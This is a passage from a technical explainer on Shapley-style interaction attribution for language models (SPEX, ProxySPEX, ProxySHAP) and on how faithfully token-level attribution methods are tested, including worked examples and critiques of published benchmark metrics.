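Removing the coordinator can stop the whole team from working, so the coordinator gets most of the credit. If the coordinator instead runs on a different model, the team keeps working and more of the credit goes to the other members. Having models guess the coalition values was a poor substitute for actually removing members. In teams with a central coordinator, the guesses had a negative R² for all four judging models, and the strongest model did worst.

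The choice of rule usually mattered less. Rankings from the Shapley value, the Owen value and the Myerson value, which accounts for who can communicate with whom, had average rank correlations of 0.76 to 1. Leave-one-out had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley value, except on the office task, where two agents had the same role and the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Removing either agent changed little because the other could do its work. Leave-one-out has the same problem with duplicate documents.

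Another experiment compares the two choices on one scale, which these figures do not. Lu and colleagues used attribution to pick the one agent whose prompt to improve. Teams succeeded on 44.2% of tasks when the agent was chosen using Shapley values based on removing agents, 49.1% with Shapley values based on improving prompts, and 48.0% with leave-one-out scores based on improving prompts. Matching the intervention to the planned change therefore added 4.9 percentage points, while Shapley values, which take more computation, added only 1.1 over leave-one-out scores.

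The result may not fully apply to words, because removing a coordinator is more drastic than masking a word, and a sentence can contain more redundancy than a team of five. But the same principle applies to prompts. Someone editing a prompt should compute scores by deleting text if they plan to shorten it, or by substituting the new wording if they plan to reword it.

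## How much do interactions matter in real prompts, and can they be computed?

Even with a suitable baseline, a real prompt has too many coalitions to run. A 100-word prompt has 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a million runs per second, running them all would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

An analyst can instead fit an interaction index of limited order to a sample of coalitions, but the number of scores grows roughly as nᵈ, where n is the number of inputs and d is the order.

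| Order | Scores for 100 words | Scores for 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| 3 | 166,750 | 166,667,500 |
| 4 | 4,087,975 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 79,375,495 | 8.3 × 10¹² |

An ordinary least-squares fit needs at least one model run per score, so scoring all pairs is practical for 100 words, but scoring larger sets soon becomes impractical. SPEX and its successors avoid listing every set by assuming that most scores are close to zero and searching for the few that are not.

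### How SPEX searches

SPEX describes the game with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. Each set of players T has a coefficient F(T), and

v(S) = the sum of (−1)^(number of players in both S and T) · F(T) over every set T

A coefficient is therefore added when an even number of T's members are present and subtracted when an odd number are. In the three-word game, the empty set's coefficient is −0.25, the average of v. The others are:

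| Set | Coefficient | Share of the variation in v |
|---|---|---|
| never | −0.25 | 2% |
| fails | 0.25 | 2% |
| impress | −0.75 | 19% |
| never, fails | 1.25 | 53% |
| never, impress | 0.25 | 2% |
| fails, impress | 0.25 | 2% |
| all three | −0.75 | 19% |

Each share is the coefficient's square divided by the sum of all seven squares. If a prediction uses only some of the coefficients, its R² is the sum of their shares. The three single-word coefficients give an R² of 0.23, the best an additive fit can achieve, while the three largest coefficients give 0.91.

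The Banzhaf interaction score of a set with s members is its Fourier coefficient times (−2)ˢ, which gives 4 × 1.25 = 5 for "never" and "fails". Small errors in the model's output stay small in Fourier coefficients but can grow in dividends. Kang and colleagues report that this made an earlier method based on dividends fail in practice.

To find the large coefficients, SPEX runs the model on 256 masks, one for each setting of eight on/off switches. It connects each word at random to some of the switches, and a word is present when an odd number of its switches are on. From the model's outputs, SPEX computes 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many sets of words that cannot be distinguished using these masks.

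Two switches are enough to show this in the three-word game. Let one control "never" and "impress" together and the other control "fails". The four masks have values 0 (keeping nothing), −1 (keeping "never" and "impress"), −2 (keeping "fails") and 3 (keeping the whole phrase). One of the four totals is (0 − (−1) − (−2) + 3)/4 = 1.5, which is the sum of the coefficients of "never, fails" (1.25) and "fails, impress" (0.25).

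SPEX then identifies which set dominates the total. It repeats the batch with some words flipped from present to absent and vice versa. Flipping a word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains it. Flipping "never" changes the total from 1.5 to −1.25 + 0.25 = −1. The sign has changed, so the dominant set contains "never" and must be "never, fails". Averaging the sizes of the two totals gives the correct coefficient, (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25.

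This example uses all eight coalitions, so it saves nothing. With 100 words, flipping one word at a time would take 100 further batches. SPEX instead flips groups of words chosen with an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels. Forty such flips are enough to identify a set of up to five words. The basic decoder always succeeds if the size of the set plus the number of misread signs is at most five, so it can identify a three-word set despite two misread signs.

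Whenever SPEX finds a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other totals that include it. This can expose another large coefficient, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds nothing new. It also uses three random wirings, because two large coefficients that share a total in one wiring will probably be separate in another. For 100 words, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model runs, and for about 1,000 to 2,000 words it takes 43,008. The coefficients SPEX finds form a surrogate, a formula that predicts v for any mask. An analyst can compute any of the interaction indices from the surrogate without running the model again.

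### How much additive scores miss

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three kinds of text. They used a small classifier, DistilBERT, on 160 film reviews, and a language model with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, while DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage. They treated sentences as players for HotpotQA and words as players for DROP and the film reviews.

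The table gives R² on random masks for some of the 17 groups of inputs. Order-2 Faith-Banzhaf is the best fit that uses pairs, and it was too slow to compute for the longer inputs.

| Dataset | Players | SHAP | Banzhaf | Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | −6.77 | 0.62 | | 0.76 |
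| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 | −5.29 | 0.44 | | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | −0.31 | 0.53 | | 0.63 |

The Banzhaf column is the most direct measure of how much interactions matter. Banzhaf values are the best additive fit to random masks, and each fit used at least 20 runs per player, so sampling error should be small. The variation they fail to predict therefore comes mostly from interactions. It makes up 16% of the total for the shortest reviews and 41% for the longest, 47% to 62% on HotpotQA, and 52% to 71% on DROP. LIME, another additive method, did about as well as Banzhaf values in all but one group.

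Kang and colleagues summarize the gain of SPEX over additive methods as about 20% in relative terms, such as an increase in R² from 0.59 to 0.71. The gain ranges from 9% to 70% across the groups with at least 64 players. On most of the shorter inputs, fitting all the pairs does nearly as well as SPEX, and it does slightly better on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences. On HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, pairs reach only 0.63, compared with 0.87 for SPEX, but inputs this short also allow fitting sets of three and four sentences, which raises R² to 0.84. SPEX is therefore most useful when there are too many sets to list.

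These percentages describe heavily masked text, and for Llama they may include reactions to the placeholder for missing words.

### Why SHAP scores below zero

Butler and colleagues report an R² below 0 for SHAP, and the same happens in 11 of Kang and colleagues' 17 groups. The main reason is probably the choice of masks. A random mask keeps about half the words, and SHAP has to match the model on the empty and full inputs, so its average prediction is halfway between the model's outputs on those two inputs, even if the model's real outputs on masked inputs are far from that.

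Suppose v is 0 for the empty input and 3 for the full one, and half-masked inputs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the Shapley values captured every difference between these masks, each prediction would be too high by 1, and R² would be 1 − 1²/0.5² = −3. In a long text, random masks all keep nearly the same share of the words, so the outputs may vary less while the predictions remain too high. This would explain why the longest reviews have the lowest R². Errors in estimating the Shapley values may lower R² further.

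### Do the interactions match human labels?

Human annotators have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and calculated what share of their members were marked sentences. SPEX had a higher share than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of model runs tested. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences.

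This shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but it is weaker evidence that the sentences interact as SPEX reports. The labels only list sentences, not which of them have to be combined, so a method that returned the marked sentences with no interactions would also get a perfect score.

Sanchez and Yu (2026) set a higher standard in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. They ask for blinded expert review that includes deliberately wrong examples, and for tests on at least dozens of varied tasks. They count SPEX, which Yu co-authored, among the methods that have difficulty meeting parts of their framework.

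### The trolley that rolls away

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. They added that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, and asked the model whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The correct answer is "true", but the model chose "false" 92.1% of the time.

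SHAP attributed the wrong answer mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong four-way interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which pushed the model toward the wrong answer. These words are typical of the original dilemma, so the model may have been answering that familiar version instead of the one in the prompt.

In a follow-up test in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is good evidence because the test changes the real prompt instead of masking it. However, the paper does not report the effect of replacing "trolley" and two other words together, so the improvement could come from how many familiar words were changed rather than which ones.

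The explanation also applies to only one model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly 11.8% of the time, but SPEX found different causes for its errors, including an interaction between the words "you haven't yet" in the final sentence about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised Llama's accuracy to 20.8%, whereas SHAP had indicated that the same sentence helped GPT-4o mini.

### ProxySPEX: learn the game with decision trees

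Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs because it assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. To test this, Butler and colleagues took the sets with the largest coefficients for reviews and for images with captions. They removed one member at a time from each set and checked whether the remaining set was also among those with the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% were.

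The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks. The tests used between 2 and 8 times n · log₂ n masks, which is 1,329 to 5,315 for 100 words.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest.
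4. Refit those coefficients to the model's outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

Decision trees suit hierarchical interactions because they add one word at a time. A tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails" can represent the effect of each word and of the pair.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer inputs from the same three text datasets and on images with captions. It was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, an additive fit that sets small scores to zero. Removing the inputs ProxySPEX identified as most influential also changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO identified. To reach the same R² on reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, but it took about a third as long on reviews and a fifth as long on captions.

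About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the R² on those two tasks. That is fewer than the number of words in each review (256 to 512), but it is still a lot for a person to read, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores.

### ProxySHAP: correct the trees' mistakes

ProxySPEX calculates the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, adds a correction. Because interaction indices are linear,

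interaction in v = interaction in the trees + interaction in (v − the trees' predictions)

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly from the leaves of the trees. This is much faster than extracting Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow exponentially with the depth of a tree. ProxySHAP estimates the second part with SHAP-IQ, which uses every measured output in the estimate for every set. SHAP-IQ multiplies each output by a factor that compensates for how rarely its coalition is sampled.

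These factors explain why the correction gets noisier as the order rises. Suppose there are 100 players and the analyst samples every coalition size equally often. One coalition that matters for a given set is the set itself.

| Set scored | Chance of drawing that coalition | Factor for its output |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 1 in 10,100 | 101 |
| Two players | 1 in 499,950 | 5,050 |
| Three players | 1 in 16,331,700 | 166,650 |

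The estimate is right on average, but a single rare draw can make it far too high or too low. For sets of k players, where k is at least 2, the bound on the variance grows as nᵏ⁻¹. Applying SHAP-IQ to the trees' errors instead of to v helps because the errors are usually smaller, but the correction often made estimates worse for three-way interactions and for large inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of runs is far above nᵏ⁻¹.

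In a comparison with earlier estimators on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. Error here means distance from the true interaction scores, whereas R² measures how well the scores predict masked outputs. An estimator can reproduce Shapley interactions perfectly even when those interactions predict masked outputs badly.

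Thies and colleagues ran every coalition to obtain true scores only for games with at most 25 players. For larger tables, they explained tree-based models, which allow exact calculation but could favor a tree-based method such as ProxySHAP. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model. Its accuracy on long prompts is less certain because nobody can calculate a language model's true scores at that length.

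### When the assumptions fail

Fourier coefficients can be perfectly hierarchical even when the inputs achieve nothing unless all of them are present. In a game where an answer needs all three documents, only the full set has a dividend, but all seven non-empty sets have Fourier coefficients of size 1/8. The single documents account for 3/7 of the variation, so the best additive fit has an R² of 0.43. This is within the range of 0.38 to 0.53 for Banzhaf values on HotpotQA, where each answer needs at most three sentences.

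The game in which any one document suffices is just as hierarchical. The double negative is not, because "never" and "fails" have a coefficient of 1.25 together but only ±0.25 each. A decision tree chooses the most useful split at each step, and splitting on either word first removes only 2% of the variation, so in a 400-word review the tree might never try the two words together. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when their trees learned poorly from artificial functions that had five-player interactions but no smaller ones.

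The rate of more than 80% suggests that such cases are uncommon. But Butler and colleagues measured it on functions that SPEX had already learned with an R² above 0.9, so it is weak evidence about prompts that SPEX cannot explain well.

Redundancy can break the sparsity assumption. If each of ten documents states the answer, the game has 1,023 non-empty coefficients, all of size 1/1,024. Only one mask in 1,024 removes every copy, so a surrogate could miss the effect and still have a high R² if other parts of the prompt also affect the output. An analyst who suspects redundancy should delete all the copies and run the model directly.

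The small number of coefficients that SPEX finds is also weak evidence for sparsity. For the longest reviews, SPEX found an average of 82, but these left 29% of the variation unexplained, and thousands of small interactions could account for it. Short inputs allow a better test because researchers can run the model on every coalition. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced all of a model's outputs on masked inputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that most interactions in language models are close to zero.

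Modeling interactions adds little for some tasks. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) studied how small cues in a prompt steer a model and found that their effects on the logit were largely additive. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for mathematics. An additive method with 300 runs did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, even though it searched 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. The comparison gave ProxySPEX a tenth of its original budget, but it shows that finding the most important components may not require knowing how they interact.

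### Larger models and new uses

The models in the long-text tests were small or old. DistilBERT is far smaller than today's chat models. ProxySPEX lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for its question-answering tests in the main text, but one with 3 billion in the appendix.

Two studies from 2026 cover larger models. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) tests whether interaction scores identify word pairs that people marked, using Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues studied 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but on short multiple-choice questions. Neither study measures how much of the output on long prompts comes from interactions, so the percentages for the small models may not apply to current ones.

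Qin and colleagues also score each model's sensitivity to their template changes. The score is the average relative change in the large interactions, from 0 (no change) to 2 (the maximum). It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is the score a model would get if every large interaction shrank to less than a quarter of its size.

Models were less sensitive when they were larger, fine-tuned, or given worked examples in the prompt. Models that use all their parameters for every token were also less sensitive than those that activate only some. In each case, the improvement came mainly from interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words, which were already the least stable, hardly improved.

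*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods for training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", using older models with up to 13 billion parameters. Distilled students had fewer large interactions than the original small models, and they usually shared more of them with the teacher. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student, the overlap with the teacher in the strongest tenth of interactions rose from 21% to between 22% and 32%, depending on the method, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

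Students also performed better when they shared more of the teacher's complex interactions, which involve at least a third of the words. The average correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for simpler interactions. To test whether complex interactions affect performance, Wang and colleagues added a training penalty that suppresses them. Calculating all of them would be impossible, so the researchers randomly divided the words into at most three blocks and treated each block as one player, leaving at most eight coalitions. The penalty improved the students' answers in most settings, but making it too strong worsened them because it also removed useful interactions the students had learned from the teacher.

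## Do token-level attributions identify what a language model used?

A surrogate from SPEX or ProxySPEX may predict a model's output on masked prompts very well, but someone looking at a heat map of a prompt usually wants to know whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that led the model to its answer. Researchers test this in four ways.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
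|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked tokens | the output depends on those tokens | whether the scores have the right sizes, and whether damaged text caused part of the change |
| Plant a known cause in irrelevant text | the method can find one decisive passage | whether it works when an answer requires reasoning |
| Compare the scores with marked evidence | the scores match what a reader would use | whether the model used the same evidence |
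| Explain known errors | the scores suggest a cause | whether that cause is the real one |

Most of the methods in these tests do not come from game theory. Gradient-based methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token. Attention-based methods start from the weights that control how much information each token receives from the others. Few of the tests include Shapley values, so the failures of these other methods are not evidence against them.

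### Removing tokens in order of their scores

A removal test masks tokens one after another, from the highest score to the lowest, then repeats this in reverse order. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The difference between the two results gives a combined score.

The workshop paper *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to BERT models that classify reviews from two datasets, SST and IMDB. It mainly studies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which is closest to the gradient-based family. LRP needs only one backward pass through the network, starting at the output and dividing each unit's score among the units that contributed to it. One version, AttnLRP, divides the score between the attention weights and the token content they multiply, while another, CP-LRP,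 passes all of it to the content.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Combined removal score, SST | Combined removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

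You et al. treat leave-one-out as the reference and conclude that LRP approximates it poorly. Yet both versions of LRP beat leave-one-out in the removal test, and on IMDB they score more than twice as high. This is probably because long reviews repeat praise or complaints, and leave-one-out gives low scores to repeated evidence. The low correlations may therefore partly reflect interactions that leave-one-out misses.

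Integrated Gradients has almost no correlation with leave-one-out on either dataset. Its combined removal score on IMDB is negative because removing its lowest-ranked tokens first did more damage than removing its highest-ranked ones first. The blank input it starts from is a plausible cause, but the test does not isolate that input's effect. Attention rollout multiplies attention weights across layers but ignores the content those weights carry.

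The paper also identifies a definite flaw in AttnLRP, whose attributions can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs with values 2, 3 and 4, for an output of 24. If it starts with 2 and 3, AttnLRP's rule gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it starts with 3 and 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function. With absent inputs set to zero, leave-one-out gives each input 24 and the Shapley value gives each 8, whichever order the network uses.

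The two AttnLRP results are the Owen values for two different groupings. Multiplying the first two inputs first has the same effect as grouping them. An analyst who computes an Owen value chooses the groups deliberately, but in AttnLRP they depend on how a programmer ordered the multiplications. This failure comes from how AttnLRP divides a joint effect, so a better baseline would not fix it.

To measure the effect in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small image classifiers that use a simplified form of attention to compute the same function and differ only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be consistent across equivalent networks and still disagree with the effects of removing inputs.

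### A metric that rewards keeping more words

Some researchers use soft perturbation instead of deleting tokens in a strict order. They scale the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each score as the probability of keeping its token. If a token is dropped, they replace its embedding with zeros. One metric, Soft-NS, is high if the output stays close to the original when high-scoring tokens are likely to be kept. Another, Soft-NC, is high if the output changes a lot when high-scoring tokens are likely to be dropped.

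*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these metrics depend on the average size of the scores. Suppose a method gives a score of 0.9 to one word in a ten-word sentence and 0.1 to each of the others. The metric then keeps 1.8 words on average. Taking the square root of every score leaves the ranking unchanged but raises that average to 3.8. The output will probably stay closer to the original, so Soft-NS rises even though the explanation has not improved.

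Their correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarize the results as the area under the curve. The next table shows how this changes the Soft-NS rankings on IMDB. The original ranking covers eight methods on Llama-3.1-8B, and the corrected rankings cover nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

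| Method | Family | Words kept originally | Original rank | Corrected ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | gradient and attention | 62 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
| Random scores | none | 80 | 2 | 9 and 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 18 | 3 | 4 and 7 |
| Last-layer attention | attention | 17 | 7 | 1 and 2 |
| Value Zeroing | removal | 8 | 8 | 2 and 1 |

Under the original metric, random scores beat six of the seven real methods. After the correction, random scores come last on both models, and Value Zeroing, which blanks one token's internal content at a time, moves from last to first or second. Much of the original ranking was therefore due to the metric.

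The correction is less convincing for Soft-NC. On SST2, a dataset of short reviews, random scores ranked first of nine on one model and second on the other. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text is involved, and they leave open whether the scores or the loss of context explains this. The zero baseline may be the cause, because zeroing out several words in a short sentence could do so much damage that the choice of words hardly matters.

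This comparison includes no Shapley methods. The test would also suit Shapley values poorly. They are shares of an output and can be negative, so an analyst would have to convert them into probabilities first, and a bad result might come from the conversion.

### HETA and the problem of marked evidence

The bias in these metrics affects how to read newer results. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) scores each token from three measurements: how much attention flows from it to the predicted token, how sharply the output curves as the token's representation changes, and how much masking the token changes the prediction. The score is the first multiplied by a weighted sum of the other two.

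On one dataset, with Llama-3.1-70B, HETA scores 9.9 on the original Soft-NC metric, without the correction, and the next-best method scores 1.55. The lead may be partly real, but it could also reflect how many words each method keeps. Only comparing the methods at equal numbers of words would settle this.

HETA's curvature term is meant to capture interactions, but its formula uses only second derivatives of the output with respect to a single token. The joint effect of "never" and "fails" would appear in the mixed derivatives between the two words, which the formula omits. The masking term responds to joint effects only as leave-one-out does, with every other token present. HETA therefore has no score for how two tokens act together.

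Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 prompts to test HETA against marked evidence. Each prompt contains a story fragment, a passage from a science text and a question about the science. In their example, the question asks where photosynthesis mainly takes place in a plant, and the answer is "leaves". GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words that supported the answer, and the researchers kept only the words both models had marked. Each method's result is the total score it gives these words minus the total score it gives the story.

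| Method | Family | Range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | attention, gradient and removal | 4.25 to 5.10 |
| ReAgent | removal | 3.35 to 3.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | −0.41 to −0.28 |
| Attention rollout | attention | −0.52 to −0.39 |

These numbers are hard to interpret. The paper states that each method's scores sum to 1 over the paragraph, and HETA's scores are never negative, so its result could not exceed 1. The published values must therefore use a different scale from the formula. A method that does no worse than chance can also get a negative result. If a paragraph has 100 tokens, of which 60 belong to the story and 15 are marked, equal scores for all tokens would give 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45. The metric could explain much of the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients and attention rollout.

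More basically, a language model can probably say where photosynthesis takes place without reading the passage. If it answers from memory, a correct attribution would give the marked words little credit, and this test would count that as an error. The HotpotQA test, in which SPEX recovered marked sentences, has the same weakness because its questions are about facts from Wikipedia. Testing with passages about made-up facts avoids this problem.

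### A password hidden in 10,000 tokens

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up fact in a long, irrelevant text. In one example, a sentence gives "Yin" as the password to "the zone of Hagazin", and the prompt ends by asking for the password. They checked that the model answered correctly, then had each method score every input token for its contribution to the answer. They counted scores on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question as correct, and scores on any other tokens as errors.

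They tested six existing methods and their own, ABO, which learns how much extra attention each token would need to make the answer more likely. They ran them on Llama-2-7B with up to 4,000 tokens, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, both with up to 10,000. The table shows the results for Mistral. The last two columns give the ratio of a relevant token's average score to an irrelevant token's, calculated from the published shares.

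| Method | Family | Correct share, 1,000 tokens | Correct share, 10,000 tokens | Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Ratio, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | none | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | gradient | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Input × gradient | gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TDD | internal predictions | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| AtMan | attention | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
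| AT2 | attention | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| TokenSHAP | game-theoretic | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| ABO | attention | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods put more than 94% of their total score on irrelevant text, and the same was true for the Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most widely used tools can be actively misleading on long prompts.

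That is true for a reader who adds up the scores of whole passages. But if every token had the same score, 99.3% of the total would fall on irrelevant text. The ratios rise with length for every method, so the methods became better at separating a typical relevant token from a typical irrelevant one. The correct share fell because there were more than ten times as many irrelevant tokens, each with a small score. The metric therefore makes the decline look worse than it is, although a ratio of 5 or 8 is still low for a sentence that fully determines the answer.

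The metric is also lenient because a method that assigned its entire score to the system prompt would get 100% without identifying the password.

The gradient-based methods did worst. With Llama-2 and 4,000 tokens, input × gradient put 1.7% of the total attribution on the relevant tokens, slightly less than the 1.9% that equal scores would give. This is probably because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. When the answer's probability is close to 1, a tiny change to the password sentence hardly affects it, although deleting the sentence would greatly reduce it. AT2 learns from removal experiments how much each of the model's attention components matters. Its heat map shows considerable weight on punctuation and common words such as "the", which Zhang and colleagues attribute to confusing the structure of attention with causal influence.

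Another experiment in the same paper gives a better impression of these methods. The researchers removed the lowest-ranked tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Method | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 59.0% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
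| Gradient norm | 80.5% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AT2 | 82.1% | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 82.3% | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

The gradient norm barely beat equal scores in the password test, yet when its ranking was used to remove 90% of the prompt, enough of the right tokens remained for 41% accuracy. A ranking can be good enough to shorten a prompt even if the scores are useless as shares of credit. This experiment did not include TokenSHAP.

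### What the tests show about Shapley methods

TokenSHAP is the only game-theoretic method in the password test. It estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, so its result does not show what the exact Shapley values would be. The description of the experiment does not give the sample size. Even one pass through all the tokens in random order takes 10,000 model runs, so estimation error is probably a major cause of the low share.

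Small errors can produce such a result. In the Mistral prompts, about 72 of the 10,000 tokens are relevant. Suppose these tokens share a total score of 1, and sampling error gives the other 9,928 an average absolute score of 0.001. The absolute scores of the irrelevant tokens then total 9.9, or 91% of the whole, even though the average relevant token scores 14 times as high as the average irrelevant one.

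The baseline may also contribute to the credit that irrelevant text receives. Zhang and colleagues assume that this text has no causal influence, which is reasonable for the complete prompt. In a random half of the prompt, however, a fragment of a story may well make "Yin" more or less likely. An exact Shapley value would correctly give that fragment some credit, because the fragment changes v. Omitted interactions are a less likely cause, because splitting the joint effect of the question and the password sentence between them would not move any credit to the irrelevant text.

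TokenSHAP did better on short prompts. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the top-ranked word of a neutral prompt with "negative" or "positive" and checked the tone of what Mistral wrote next.

| Method choosing the word | Negative continuations after "negative" | Positive continuations after "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| AT2 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| TDD | 75.4% | 59.9% |
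| TokenSHAP | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| ABO | 89.7% | 81.5% |

TokenSHAP was the best of the existing methods here, which fits the view that its problem on long prompts is mainly sampling. But the experiment has no result for replacing a randomly chosen word, and inserting "negative" almost anywhere might darken the tone. TokenSHAP was less successful on prompts that provoke toxic text. Blanking out the words it selected lowered the average toxicity score from 0.53 to 0.41, compared with 0.28 for AT2.

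Some researchers use the term "token noise" for large scores on words that carry little information, such as articles. When the score is a Shapley value, there are three possible causes. The estimate may be poor, which more samples would reveal. The baseline may be unsuitable, for instance if deleting "the" leaves an ungrammatical sentence that the model handles badly. Or the model may really react to the word, in which case the attribution is correct, even though the behavior is surprising. The third cause is realistic, since Qin and colleagues found that trivial changes to a template can alter a model's answer. Rewriting the sentence naturally without the word helps to distinguish the second cause from the third. The heat map for AT2 isn't evidence of token noise in Shapley values, because AT2 is not a Shapley method.

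Sampling error disappears if the game is simple enough to solve exactly. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) look for the tokens in a source text that support a particular word in a model's answer, such as a year or a name. They store every source token with a numerical representation of the text before it. For a word in the answer, they find the stored tokens with the most similar preceding text and let them vote on what the word should be. A coalition of tokens is worth 1 if its vote produces the word the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. An existing algorithm computes the exact Shapley values of such a game in time proportional to the square of the number of tokens.

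Suppose the model answers "Yin", and only the most similar token in each coalition votes. The source has three candidates, from most to least similar: "Yin", "Vin" and another "Yin". Any coalition with the first "Yin" is worth 1. Without it, a coalition is worth 1 only if it contains the second "Yin" and not "Vin". The Shapley values are 5/6 for the first "Yin", −1/6 for "Vin" and 1/3 for the second "Yin".

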